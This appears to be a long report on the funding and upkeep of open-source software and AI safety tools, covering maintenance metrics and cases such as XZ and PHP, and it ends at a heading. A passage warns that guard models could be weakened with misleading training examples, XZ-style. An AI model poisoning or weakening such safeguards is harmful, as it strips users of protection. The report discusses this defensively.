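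Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency gives a clearer picture of what its money buys, because it pays for work under contract. The German economy ministry launched it in 2022 as the Sovereign Tech Fund, and it changed its name in November 2024 when it widened its remit. The fund's contracts start at €50,000, have no upper limit and run for six to 24 months. Even at one minimum contract each, the 187 projects in its portfolio would total more than €9 million, and the real figure is probably well above that.

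Domenech Burin, who works for the agency, describes the contracts of four early recipients. The money for curl, a data transfer tool that runs in phones, cars and televisions, went mainly on working through a backlog of 122 bugs. The money for the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main package registry for Python, went mostly on new features. The contracts for Fortran, a language for scientific computing, paid for modernising its compiler and package manager, and those for RubyGems, the Ruby equivalent of PyPI, paid for strengthening routine maintenance. So even a fund whose mission is maintenance pays for a good deal of development.

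The Open Source Pledge, an initiative of the software company Sentry, tries to reach the many companies that use open source and pay nothing. It asks each company to give $2,000 a year per developer on its staff directly to maintainers or foundations of its choice. Vlad Miricioiu, who began working on the pledge about two years ago, put the total so far at $7.2 million in an interview, RedMonk's *Vlad Miricioiu on the Software Stewardship Lab* (2026). That equals two years of payments at the full rate for about 1,800 developers, fewer than a single large technology company can employ.

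Miricioiu also found that some firms would have trouble contributing even if they wanted to. Companies asked whom they should pay, and when Miricioiu traced the software they relied on, the records were incomplete. Some components contain other people's code in compiled form, which no manifest lists. The economic models, by contrast, assume that a firm knows which shared goods it uses.

A new group of payers appeared in 2026, after AI models became good enough to find genuine flaws faster than maintainers could repair them. The team behind OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, told the reporter Kevin Poireault that its security inbox had grown from about nine messages a month to roughly 70. Poireault (2026), in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, lists five responses:

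- Lightwell, which IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat launched in May
- Athena, from the security firm Chainguard, in mid-June
- the Open Source Enterprise Resiliency Alliance (OSERA), which the Linux Foundation's forum for financial firms set up in June
- Akrites, from the Linux Foundation itself, at the end of June
- the Open Secure AI Alliance, which NVIDIA introduced in July

Lightwell has $5 billion behind it, about 250 times what Alpha-Omega had granted in four years. But a Red Hat engineer told Poireault that Lightwell's mission is to meet the needs of Red Hat's enterprise customers, so the money is better understood as a company's investment in its own product than as a donation to shared tools.

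The Open Secure AI Alliance, now a Linux Foundation project, invites partners to contribute tools, models and research. Its website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, lists no budget. The Alliance has also proposed a confidential exchange for reports of AI incidents and near misses. The exchange would overlap with the reporting duties in AI law, but joining would be voluntary.

Some people close to the work doubt that alarm over AI-fueled cyberattacks will bring lasting money to open-source projects. Nils Adermann, a board member of the foundation that supports the PHP programming language, told Politico Europe, "I worry that people will just not care enough to actually do anything", as quoted in Slashdot's *Will AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Lead to Better Funding for Critical Open Source Projects?* (2026).

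### Who pays for AI safety tools

ROOST launched at the Paris summit with $27 million from Google, OpenAI, Discord, Roblox and others, according to Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding* (2025). Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, is a founding partner. The plan covered review consoles such as Coop, tools for detecting child sexual abuse material, and classifiers for other harms. Roblox also contributed software, a model that detects abuse in audio clips. The partner companies agreed to use the tools and contribute code.

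The $27 million ROOST raised would come to a little under $7 million a year over four years, more than Alpha-Omega's average of about $5 million. ROOST also concentrates its money on a few products, while Alpha-Omega has divided its money among more than 70 grants. But $27 million is what ROOST raised, not what it has spent, and its early work has been building products. Upkeep becomes a substantial cost once other organisations depend on a product.

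Discord and Roblox have an obvious use for the tools because both host huge volumes of users' messages. Discord's chief legal officer, Clint Smith, told Platformer that the company had to build what Snap, Reddit and others had already built separately. A shared tool saves such a company money even if nobody else contributes, so Discord fits Olson's pattern, in which the large member pays.

British taxpayers pay for Inspect through the UK AI Security Institute. The institute uses it for its own tests, so the government has a reason to keep it working. No developer can withdraw the money if a test gives an embarrassing result, but a change of government or a spending cut could still end this funding.

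Developers pay for much of the rest, including PyRIT, gpt-oss-safeguard and Llama Guard. NVIDIA, which backs garak, both trains models and sells chips to other developers. Most of the cost is staff time and computing, which again do not appear in grant records.

How much the source of funding matters depends on the tool. A guard model that sorts posts on a gaming forum is not used to evaluate the company that made it, but an attack tester might be, if a regulator or a customer ran it against its sponsor's latest model. The open code is a partial safeguard, because anyone can read the existing tests and notice a weak one. A missing test is much harder to notice. Outsiders can add missing tests, though they need somebody to pay for the work.

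A pooled fund for AI evaluation could stop one company from shaping a test to suit its own model. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already give to a similar fund, Alpha-Omega, which passes money on to projects that none of them controls. An evaluation fund would do less to counter interests that all the donors share, such as a preference for tests that don't delay releases.

### Which motives companies admit to

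The best evidence on why companies support open source AI comes from projects they have donated to foundations. *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence* (Osborne, 2024) examines 43 AI software projects that companies donated to two foundations under the Linux Foundation. Osborne read the companies' pitches from before the donations and blog posts from after them, sent maintainers a questionnaire, and held 12 interviews.

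Maintainers of 16 projects answered the questionnaire, and all of them rated attracting outside contributors as an important reason for the donation. Fourteen named wider adoption, 13 the move to neutral governance, 12 the company's reputation and 10 influence over industry standards. One maintainer said the company expected to benefit from "a community helping us achieve our own goals". Several developers spoke of wanting to give something back, and in six of the 16 cases the developers drove the decision themselves.

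These are stated motives from people who chose to respond, and none of them maintained PyTorch, the best-known project in the group. Osborne was a research contractor for the Linux Foundation at the time, though a British research council funded the study. The result is still fairly credible, because biased donors would probably overstate their generosity, and these donors tended to cite self-interest.

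Osborne's list of motives does not include making AI safer. That is unsurprising, since the projects were general-purpose software, but it means the study can't show that companies would support safety tools for safety's sake. *The Business of Open-Sourcing Artificial Intelligence* (Osborne, 2025), an Oxford thesis, combines this study with three others, including one on the public and private funding of scikit-learn, a community-run machine-learning library.

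### When a main donor leaves

A company that donates software to attract outside contributors may well hope to do less of the work itself. Meta gave PyTorch, a framework for building AI models, to a foundation. Osborne describes a study by Yue and Nagle, who found that Meta's contributions then fell significantly while those of companies such as chip makers rose. App developers and cloud providers contributed no more than before, and overall activity did not increase.

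PyTorch kept its level of activity because other companies' sales depended on it. For example, a chip that runs PyTorch badly is hard to sell. Far fewer companies sell something that depends on a test for dangerous behaviour in AI models. Illinois's audit requirement could change that from 2028, since auditors would earn money by testing developers' compliance and might find it worth paying to maintain the tools. In that case, the tools would be funded because of the rule.

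A departure affects smaller projects more. The maintainer of Ludwig, a tool for building AI models, told Osborne that he had donated it to a foundation so it would survive a company reorganisation and his own exit. The maintainers of Kedro, a data-science tool that began inside a consultancy, recalled clients asking what would happen if the team no longer existed tomorrow.

ROOST's founders had seen a more abrupt version. Smyte, a start-up, scanned other companies' platforms, including Discord's, for abuse and spam. Twitter bought Smyte in 2018 and cut off its clients 30 minutes after announcing the purchase, according to a TechCrunch report cited by Platformer. Open source protects users against such a cutoff because they keep their own copies and the right to change them. But it gives them no new fixes once the donor has gone, and a small deployer with no engineers can't write its own.

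Donors can cause problems even if they don't withdraw completely. According to the registries' letter, foundations run permanent services on grants and sponsorships with end dates, which makes it hard to hire staff or plan ahead. Alpha-Omega, itself a grant-maker, signed the letter.

### Whether money buys better practice

A lack of funding matters less if funding does not improve a tool. In *O$$ Security*, a study for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Meyers and Brackett (2024) tested whether funded projects follow better security practices. They took about 1,000 of the most popular packages, or reusable software components, from each of two registries, PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. They used one program to look for signs of funding from six sources, such as GitHub Sponsors, through which people and companies pay developers. They used another, OpenSSF's Scorecard,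 to score each project from 0 to 10 on practices like code review and automated testing.

| Funding source | Average score, Python | Average score, npm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.17 | 4.30 |
| Any | 5.58* | 4.26 |
| GitHub Sponsors, organisation | 6.01* | 5.68* |
| GitHub Sponsors, individual | 5.52* | 4.31 |
| Tidelift | 6.55* | 4.34 |
| Open Collective | 6.36* | 5.42* |

The asterisks mark differences from unfunded projects that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Tidelift is a company that pays maintainers on behalf of its business customers, and Open Collective is a fundraising platform. Every kind of funding was associated with better practice for Python, but only two kinds were for npm.

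The npm result is less reliable than it looks. Meyers and Brackett also broke the scores down by number of funders, and those figures imply averages of about 4.5 for funded npm projects and 4.2 for unfunded ones, a gap that the table above does not show. The same calculation for Python gives 5.58, exactly as reported, so the discrepancy is probably an error in one set of npm numbers.

Even the Python result cannot show that money causes good practice. The data come from a single point in time, and a well-run project is more likely to ask for money and get it. A third factor could also raise both, such as a foundation that helps with fundraising and requires certain standards. *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities* (2026), in its review of earlier research, notes that the effect of donations depends strongly on a project's size, maturity and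 community. The Python study also recorded only whether a project had a source of funds, not how much it received, so a token donation counted the same as a salary.

Tidelift requires the projects it funds to have a written security policy. Its npm projects scored 6.5 points higher than unfunded ones on the check for such a policy, but about one point lower on the check for active maintenance. In a separate trial that Meyers and Brackett describe, Tidelift paid 26 projects to improve their Scorecard marks, and the marks rose steadily over 20 months while those of other projects stayed flat or fell. Conditional payment works somewhat like a private rule, and maintainers did what it required, though a security policy is much easier to write than secure code.

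Domenech Burin's study of the Sovereign Tech Fund goes further towards establishing cause. It compares 12 code repositories belonging to PyPI, curl, Fortran and RubyGems with 62 similar repositories that the fund did not support. It uses quarterly data on the unfunded repositories, going back to 2015, to estimate what each funded one would have done without the money. After funding, there were about 144 per cent more commits (saved changes to the code) than estimated, and maintainers accepted about 176 per cent more changes.

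The number of contributors barely changed. New bug reports and requests more than tripled, while the rise in closed ones was too uncertain to count as an effect. New releases fell by an estimated half or slightly less, just short of statistical significance. Domenech Burin advises using the estimates only as signs of direction, since their sizes vary widely between projects, and the four projects were among the first that the fund chose. The agency also employs the study's author. Still, a large rise in activity with no rise in contributors suggests that the contracts paid for more hours from existing contributors. When a contract ends, after two years at most, the project has the same few maintainers and a longer list of requests.

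## Do tools stay maintained? What code repositories show

Code repositories show whether anyone maintained a tool, not just whether somebody paid for upkeep, as funding records do. Every commit has a date and an author, and public platforms such as GitHub also keep bug reports, proposed changes and replies. Researchers can therefore look for maintenance decay in thousands of projects at once, though it is hard to distinguish neglected tools from those that need no maintenance.

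### Dead or finished?

The simplest measure of maintenance is the date of the last commit, but it can mislead in both directions. Nesbitt (2026), in *Weekend at Bernie's*, points out that many of the packages other software relies on most are about forty lines long and complete, so a last commit in 2019 may only mean that nothing needed fixing. A neglected project can also look active because bots keep proposing routine updates that nobody accepts.

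Releases matter more to users, since most people install a released version and never touch the repository. Sometimes a volunteer's fix reaches the project's code, but the only account that can publish new versions belongs to someone who has left. Counting releases would reveal that problem, but it would also make a finished forty-line package look abandoned.

Nesbitt's own test is whether anybody responds, and it sorts projects into four classes:

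- Active projects had regular commits from people, or a release, in the past year.
- Dormant projects had little or no development, but someone with the right to change the code did something, such as closing a bug report.
- Dead projects have an owner who archived them, which makes the repository read-only, or they received reports or proposed changes and nobody with that right reacted.
- Unknown projects received nothing and did nothing, so there has been no test of whether anyone is there.

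This measure is much better than a date, but a project doesn't count as dead if its maintainer closes one spam report a year. It also works only if someone files a report.

In *Understanding the Response to Open-Source Dependency Abandonment in the npm Ecosystem*, Miller, Jahanshahi and colleagues instead look for a sudden stop in activity. They count a package as abandoned if it had at least two years with ten or more recorded actions each, such as commits and replies, followed by two years with none. They also count it if the owner has announced the end of maintenance, for example by archiving the repository. When they tried allowing as few as three commits a year in the quiet period, the rule included too many finished packages that someone still maintained occasionally. The strict rule misses projects that decline gradually, so it undercounts abandoned packages.

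Miller and colleagues also use a survival curve, which in their study shows the share of projects that have not yet removed an abandoned package as time passes. The method can be used when some projects' records are shorter than others. Suppose 100 projects use a package when its maintainers leave. Ten remove it in the first year, and the records of 30 others end with that year. Of the 60 that remain, six remove it in the second year. The curve is at 0.90 after one year and at 0.90 × 54/60 = 0.81 after two. A plain count of 16 removals in 100 would give 0.84, because it treats the 30 projects whose records ended as if they had kept the package. The survival estimate depends on those 30 behaving like the rest, which is doubtful if their records ended because they were abandoned too.

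### The same decay, from 12 to 93 per cent

Nesbitt applied the response test to 5,874 repositories behind the most heavily used packages in 16 registries. In May 2026, 48.8 per cent were active, 20.2 per cent dormant, 12.1 per cent dead and 18.9 per cent unknown. More than half of the 713 dead repositories had no archive notice. In a follow-up, *Dumb Ways for an Open Source Project to Die*, Nesbitt calls this the "ghost maintainer" and the most common way for a project to end. Reports go unanswered, and no filter flags the project because its owner never formally closed it.

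PyPI, the Python registry, is the most relevant one for AI safety tools, since Inspect, garak and PyRIT are all Python packages. On PyPI, 73 per cent of the repositories were active and 8 per cent were dead, compared with 36 per cent active and 11 per cent dead on npm, where hundreds of tiny utilities receive no reports.

Miller and colleagues studied npm packages that had at least 10,000 downloads in at least one month between 2015 and 2020. They excluded packages with too little activity to judge, and 15 per cent of the remaining 28,100 were abandoned within those six years. Only 18 per cent of the projects that relied directly on an abandoned package removed it. Projects treat ordinary updates in roughly the same way, so this reflects general habits more than indifference to abandonment. Users were 1.58 times as likely to remove a package at any given moment if its owner had announced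 the end of maintenance, a step that takes a few minutes.

Companies that sell security products report figures that sound similar but count different things. IT Brew's *The challenge of continuity in open-source development* reports a 2026 finding by Sonatype, a software supply chain firm, that "up to 15%" of the open source components in companies' software have reached the end of their life. That is the top of a range, which HeroDevs, a seller of support for discontinued software that supplied data for Sonatype's report, gives as 5 to 15 per cent. According to Sonatype's *Methodology*, the firm took more than 3,000 companies' component lists, identified all of each component's dependencies, and calculated the unsupported share of each list.

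Sonatype also counted about 81,000 unsupported package versions with known, unrepaired flaws. To correct for gaps in its database, it used a model to estimate the total across all registries at more than 400,000. Both figures count versions, so one abandoned project with forty flawed releases can be counted forty times.

The most alarming percentages count products that contain even one unmaintained component. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, found that 42 per cent of services rely on libraries that are no longer actively maintained, according to ITPro's *Surging third-party risks create software vulnerability headaches for developer teams*. Black Duck, a firm that audits code, found at least one component with no activity for two years in 93 per cent of the 947 commercial codebases it examined, according to *4 mainteneurs ou moins signent 80 % des commits* (2026) on the French news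 site Actu Alt Plus. If only 1 per cent of components were inactive, and these were scattered at random, a codebase with 265 components would have a 93 per cent chance of containing one. Black Duck's figure is therefore compatible with a low rate of abandonment, and it also counts finished packages as inactive.

For a shared tool, the 12 to 15 per cent from Nesbitt and from Miller and colleagues is the fairest guide, because these researchers try to separate dead projects from finished ones. But they describe the most popular packages, and a safety tool with a few hundred users has fewer people to notice that maintenance has stopped or to take it over.

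### How few people do the work

Another measure is how many developers a project depends on. The standard work is *Census III*, which the Linux Foundation and Harvard researchers published in December 2024, based on more than 12 million observations of software in use at over 10,000 companies. Actu Alt Plus reports that in 64 per cent of the most used projects, four or fewer developers wrote 80 per cent of the commits. Among the leading projects outside npm, a single developer did so in 17 per cent, and one or two did in 40 per cent.

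In October 2026, the headline of a Tom's Hardware article, *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* (Ferreira, 2026), claimed that "nearly half" of critical open source software relies on one or two low-paid maintainers. The figure almost certainly comes from a small count published less than two weeks earlier, sheets.works' *The people holding up the internet*, which found that 11 of 23 projects (48 per cent) had one or two regular contributors. According to Linux Stans' *11 of 23 Core Open Source Projects* (2026), the count's author, a Reddit user, included everyone with ten or more changes in the year to 7 October 2026, leaving out merges and bots.

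Even if the 23 projects were a random sample, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere from 29 to 67 per cent. The sample was not random, because the author picked software that phones, browsers and servers depend on. The threshold of ten changes is also arbitrary, and it counts a spelling correction the same as a major repair. Counting changes also misses people who review other people's code. The 40 per cent figure in *Census III* is similar but is based on a different definition, so it supports "many" better than "nearly half".

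A project with few contributors can still be maintained. Todd Miller has looked after sudo, the command that grants administrator rights on Macs and Linux servers, since the early 1990s, and he made 5,408 of its 5,409 changes between 2008 and 2018. The danger is that maintenance may stop when such a person does. When the one regular author of core-js, a package that lets old browsers run new code, was away for about ten months in 2020, changes almost stopped while downloads nearly doubled. Projects often cite download figures as proof of health, but these can keep rising long after the work has ended.

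### The record of AI safety tools so far

AI safety tools are young, and most of the best known have owners with staff.

| Tool | Owner | First public release | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for restricting what a chatbot does | NVIDIA | April 2023 | Same owner since launch |
| garak | NVIDIA | 2023 | Began as an independent project |
| Rebuff, a detector of hidden instructions in prompts | Protect AI | 2023 | Owner archived it in 2025 |
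| LLM Guard, a set of input and output filters | Palo Alto Networks | 2023 | Protect AI bought its maker in January 2024; Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI in July 2025 |
| Llama Guard | Meta | December 2023 | Version 4 followed in April 2025 |
| PyRIT | Microsoft | February 2024 | Microsoft's red team had used it since 2022 |
| Inspect | UK AI Security Institute | May 2024 | The Institute runs its own tests on it |
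| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | October 2025 | Adapted from an internal tool |
| Coop | ROOST | Version 1.0 in June 2026 | Made by a nonprofit for outside platforms |

The two tools with the most troubled histories belonged to the same start-up, so they are closer to one case than two. An acquisition doesn't necessarily hurt a tool, since the buyer may have more engineers. Still, the owners that have kept their tools longest mostly use them in their own work, as the UK institute does with Inspect.

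Launch dates and changes of owner are easy to record, but placing a tool in one of Nesbitt's classes also requires a year of its bug reports, merged changes and releases, and the number of people who can publish a new version. A famous owner doesn't guarantee continued maintenance. Dan Lorenc, who runs the security company Chainguard, told IT Brew that open source is "abandoned the minute you slap that license on it". He sometimes gets bug reports about old weekend projects, in one case from a bank that was using the code.

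### Why AI safety tools age faster

A function that compares two pieces of text will work just as well in ten years, but a filter written for the chatbots of 2023 will not stay useful that long because the systems it guards and the people who attack them keep changing.

New models are the most frequent reason that safety tools go out of date. An attack tester needs code that connects it to each developer's service, and that code breaks when the service changes. Its attacks also become less useful as developers train new models to resist the published ones, and a clean result may then show only that the model was trained on those attacks. In evaluation frameworks, a question like the one about Jackson's boots no longer distinguishes between models once they all answer it correctly.

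Repairing a safety tool's existing code can't make it cover new media. The first Llama Guard classified only text, and Meta had to train a new model to cover images. Agents, which carry out tasks instead of just replying, are even harder to cover. A filter that checks messages may flag none of them while the agent deletes a customer's files.

The usual measures of maintenance also fail for guard models. A guard model is mainly a file of trained parameters, which nobody edits after publication, so its repository can become inactive the day after launch and still hold the best filter available. The sign of upkeep is a newer version, which requires new examples and another round of training, more work than a volunteer can do in an evening.

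An abandoned tool can also block updates to other software. Packages often declare which versions of other packages they work with. Nesbitt describes the problem that arises when an abandoned package requires an old version of one that is still maintained. The user cannot install the newer, repaired version until somebody edits one line of the abandoned package, which no longer has a maintainer to do it. A neglected guard library could in this way keep a deployer on a faulty version of the software that runs its model.

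A safety filter ages more slowly if the deployer keeps running the open-weight model it was released with instead of switching models every few months. But even with the same model, attackers learn new ways around the filter. Two years without changes is therefore a worse sign for most AI safety tools than for an ordinary package. Many inactive npm packages are simply finished, but safety tools rarely are.

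### What AI does to the workload

AI is giving maintainers more to review. OpenSSL's security inbox had grown nearly eightfold by mid-2026, and Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux maintainer, told IT Brew that AI had increased bug reports for Linux too. The curl project stopped paying for reports of security flaws at the end of January 2026, after a flood of worthless ones, many of them written by AI. The amount of proposed code is also growing. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* that six authors writing for the technology policy council of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists, argue that someone trusted must still judge all of this code, even if its quality improves.

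The people who do this extra work have little time. IT Brew cites a 2024 survey of more than 400 maintainers in which six in ten described themselves as unpaid hobbyists and over a third had considered quitting.

Users are under pressure too. OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey of 308 people who work on security. Eighty-three per cent were concerned about the upkeep that comes with a high volume of component updates, but only 44 per cent felt prepared for it. Sixty per cent said AI coding tools had increased the number of outside components in their code, and 58 per cent said they were shipping code faster than security review could keep up. These answers are people's impressions, and the head of ActiveState, which co-sponsored the survey, wrote the post. Only 23 per cent of respondents without a dedicated security role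 for AI threats fixed most new alerts right away, against 43 per cent of teams with one. Nearly every small deployer lacks such a role.

AI also does a growing part of the upkeep. Nesbitt (2026) scanned the critical repositories for commits whose authors had declared using AI. Their share rose from 0.48 per cent in August 2025 to 5.32 per cent in July 2026. The true share is higher, since many people don't declare it. Nearly all of the increase came from people who credited an AI assistant, while the share that autonomous agents wrote under their own names hardly changed, from 0.40 to 0.41 per cent. Ten repositories accounted for 41 per cent of the declared commits, and most active projects had none.

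The more promising uses of AI reduce the work that reaches maintainers. A GitHub and Microsoft pilot, codenamed MDASH, turned thousands of raw AI findings into 99 checked, private reports for six projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). Zorz reports that Google's CodeMender agent contributed 72 security fixes between April and October 2025 to open source projects, some with as many as 4.5 million lines of code.

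### Does cheaper upkeep solve the problem?

*What makes some open source updates so difficult?* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a Google study in which engineers logged the time they spent on 54 updates to the company's own copies of open source packages in 2024. The median was 2.2 hours but the average was 13.9, because one update took an estimated 400 hours, more than half the total. In the updates that lasted over two days, most of the time went on repairing other software that the new version had broken. The sample covers under 1 per cent of Google's updates in the period, nearly all in one programming language, and it predates today's coding agents. The study suggests that routine updates already took little time and that most of the time to be saved is in the rare, messy cases, many of which coding agents can now take on.

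But once a repair is written, somebody still has to judge it, publish it and get users to install it. Of Nesbitt's 713 dead repositories, 243 had received at least one proposed change in the past year and accepted none. Some of those changes were fixes that users needed. Better coding agents would add more proposals without clearing the backlog, because the projects lack a person with the right to accept and publish them. Among the dead and dormant packages, 1,414 had exactly one account that could publish.

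If a tool's maintainer is absent, users can copy the code and repair it themselves, which AI makes much easier. But in Google's study, packages with company-specific changes took three times as long to update at the median, although the averages were the same. And if forty firms each repair their own copy of a safety test, their scores can no longer be compared, and comparing them was much of the reason for having the test.

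Opinions differ most on the step of judging a repair, and machine-checked proofs are the best reason to think that this step will also take less work. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that the AI model Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open source libraries, in some cases after repairing bugs. One property is that test programs built from a certain library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) compares this work with an earlier proof, for the core of an operating system, that took 20 person-years. Software checks the proof, so the reviewer only has to decide whether the property is the right one.

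That could remove most of the review burden for a safety tool's ordinary software, such as the code in Inspect that reads a dataset and logs the answers. It does much less for the part that makes it a safety tool. A proof would need a formal specification of what a filter should block, and no one can write one that covers every message that helps a poisoner and none that helps a pharmacist. Someone has to decide what counts as harmful and keep revising that decision. AI can draft and test the revisions, but a project still needs an owner who is responsible for the result.

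Tools like gpt-oss-safeguard sharply reduce maintainers' work by letting the deployer decide the safety policy. But a clinic or school with no safety team must then notice for itself when its policy is out of date, and a failure to notice would not appear in any commit log.

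## Case reports of neglected projects and their rescue

A repository can show that people have stopped working on a project, but not what happens to those who relied on it. Case reports describe those effects for a few famous projects, usually in the words of people who were involved. The cases can be compared by asking who depended on the project, who paid for it, what went wrong, who repaired it and how fast, and what changed afterwards.

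### Heartbleed and the money that followed

OpenSSL encrypts the traffic of a large share of the world's websites. In April 2014 its maintainers fixed Heartbleed, a flaw that had let attackers read passwords and other secrets from servers' memory for two years. The internet monitoring firm Netcraft estimated that about half a million trusted sites were vulnerable. Steve Marquess, who managed the project's finances, wrote that week that donations usually came to about $2,000 a year. Business customers paid much more under contract, but for work they requested. Only one developer worked on OpenSSL full time.

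A Google researcher reported the OpenSSL flaw on 1 April, and the fix came out on 7 April. Later that month the Linux Foundation set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative, through which about a dozen technology companies each promised $100,000 a year for three years. The initiative paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers. Other early grants went to OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to remote servers, and to the Network Time Protocol, which keeps computers' clocks in sync.

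Free-riding doesn't fully explain why this money came so late. $100,000 is trivial for Google or Microsoft, and either would have gained by paying the whole bill. They seem not to have known how few people were doing the work. They paid once they knew, and OpenSSL still has a working team twelve years later. Of these cases, Heartbleed best fits the idea that neglected projects need attention and money.

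### Log4j, XZ and Ingress NGINX

A fund can only help the projects its managers think of. Log4j, the Java logging component, was not among the Initiative's early recipients, and volunteers at the Apache Software Foundation maintained it in their spare time. In 2013 they accepted a contributor's new feature that contained a security flaw. An engineer at Alibaba's cloud business reported it privately on 24 November 2021. The details became public on 9 December and Apache announced a fix the next day, but the volunteers had to issue three more releases before the end of the month to close related holes.

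Money might have prevented the Log4j incident. The Cyber Safety Review Board, the US government panel that investigated, thought a security review in 2013 could have caught the flaw. Money would have helped much less with the clean-up, because many companies did not know which of their products contained Log4j. The Board reported that one federal department spent 33,000 hours on its response, and it expected vulnerable copies to stay in use for a decade or longer. CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to patch or disconnect affected systems by 23 December, but it could not give that order to private companies. Alpha-Omega and the $150 million plan for open source security both date from the following months.

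Lasse Collin was the sole, unpaid maintainer of XZ Utils, compression software included in nearly every version of Linux. In 2022 he wrote publicly about long-term mental health problems, while several accounts that nobody has traced to real people pressed for a change of maintainer. A contributor using the name Jia Tan, who had been sending useful changes since 2021, gained the right to publish releases. In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version containing a hidden back door. In late March Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking half a second too long, traced the delay to XZ and reported the back door. Linux distributors withdrew that version before it reached most of their stable editions, and Collin published a clean one at the end of May.

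A grant would have let Collin do the work in paid hours, but Collin also needed a colleague whose identity somebody had checked. The attacker exploited the usual advice to overworked maintainers, which is to accept more help. AI safety tools are an obvious target for the same trick, because people whose messages a guard model blocks have a reason to weaken it. A few misleading training examples would also be harder to spot than hidden code.

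In November 2025 the Kubernetes project announced that it would retire Ingress NGINX and stop issuing fixes in March 2026. Kubernetes is a widely used system for running software across many machines, and Ingress NGINX directs outside traffic to the applications that run on it. The Kubernetes leadership estimated in January 2026 that about half of Kubernetes installations relied on Ingress NGINX. For years one or two people had maintained it after work and at weekends. Before the retirement was announced, critical flaws had put the project in the news in March 2025 and the maintainers had said they meant to wind it down, but no new help came. Large companies pay many engineers to work on Kubernetes itself, but none of them took on Ingress NGINX.

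Users at least got four months' notice. Miller and colleagues found that people remove an abandoned package sooner if its owner has announced that maintenance is ending.

The External Secrets Operator, which delivers passwords to applications on Kubernetes, fared better. Its exhausted maintainers stopped making releases in August 2025 and appealed for long-term help, and enough people came forward for releases to resume that autumn. Those people could have helped a year earlier but did so once the updates stopped, much like the firms in the economic example that pay when each believes the project depends on its own share.

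### PHP: who depended on it and who paid

PHP, a programming language for websites, already had a foundation, grants and paid developers when its own crisis came in October 2026. That makes it a harder test than Heartbleed for the view that neglected projects simply need money.

An estimated 70 per cent of websites use PHP. *PHP Foundation*, the Foundation's donation page on Open Collective, gives 78 per cent, but only of sites whose programming language is known, and the lower figure probably has the same limit. Governments also use PHP heavily. *Digital Sovereignty Is Written in PHP* (Bergmann, 2026) reports 770 live European Commission sites on one PHP platform and a German programme worth €108 million over four years to move federal websites to another.

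The PHP Foundation pays developers to work on the language but doesn't control the PHP community's decisions. Its income in 2025 was $730,534 (The PHP Foundation, 2026).

| Period | Donated | Left after fees | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | $712,484 | $622,211 | $133,285 |
| 2023 | $478,767 | $418,669 | $275,181 |
| 2024 | $683,550 | $600,440 | $635,487 |
| 2025 | $730,534 | $645,191 | $784,376 |

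The PHP Foundation chose to overspend by about $139,000 in 2025 to keep its developers. Its reserves appear to be roughly $458,000, or seven months of spending at that year's rate. It had 536 sponsors, substantially fewer than the year before. Its developers wrote 42 per cent of the changes to PHP's core in 2025, and the Foundation admits that without one particular developer, nobody would maintain PHP's Windows version.

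About two-fifths of the money the Foundation has collected came from Automattic (the company behind WordPress.com), JetBrains (which sells programming tools) and Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund. GoDaddy, one of the largest web hosting companies, has given $48,000. None of the big cloud companies is among the ten largest donors, though several fund the Foundation indirectly through Alpha-Omega.

A language with a small budget and a vast number of users is not necessarily neglected, because a mature language might need little upkeep. Bergmann compares the German €108 million with the Foundation's income but explicitly declines to base an argument on the two numbers. What happened to one repair is better evidence that PHP was short of people.

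### Two years from suspicion to repair

In 2024 the Sovereign Tech Agency paid for PHP's first outside security audit in years. According to the PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025), the budget covered only the most critical parts of the code. The auditors found 27 issues, 17 of them with security implications. The Foundation announced in April 2025 that PHP's developers had dealt with them all.

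That was true of the 27, but a developer under contract to the Foundation had seen signs of a deeper problem in the core of PHP while repairing one of them. People on the project suspected that an attacker could use it, but nobody found a way, and problems with obvious effects took priority. Whittaker (2026) writes in *PHP had a rough week for security* that the bugs were worrying but unexploitable, so they went unfixed.

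The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) gives a fuller account that is more critical of the project. The security team developed several competing fixes, but each had a drawback, such as breaking existing websites, giving attackers a new way to knock servers offline, or forcing many add-on developers to change their code. The team made decisions by consensus, could not agree on which drawback to accept, and feared releasing the wrong fix. The few developers who knew that part of PHP well were busy with other duties. Work stalled and restarted over months, which the Foundation calls a "structural failure" of both the decision process and the team's resources.

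More money could have eased the shortage of specialists, though slowly, since few people know PHP's core that well. It would not have settled a disagreement among people who each had a veto.

An AI-assisted audit ended the delay. On 30 July 2026 the security firm Calif began auditing PHP under Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that gives open source projects access to its restricted security models. On 11 August a Calif researcher, using GPT-5.6 Sol, reported a working attack with the same root cause as the 2024 problem, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*. OpenAI separately reported the same root cause that day, and the security company Wiz sent in its own findings on 24 August. Wiz's researchers thought the attack was close to the limit of what people could have worked out unaided (quoted in Krebs, 2026, *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today*).

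The two flaws, which the press called PHP2Shell, could each let a stranger run commands on a website's server, an attack known as remote code execution (RCE). According to Wiz, every version of PHP from the past decade had at least one of them. From 11 August, fixing them was the top priority for all the Foundation's security staff, who worked through weekends and around the clock.

### The leak and the early release

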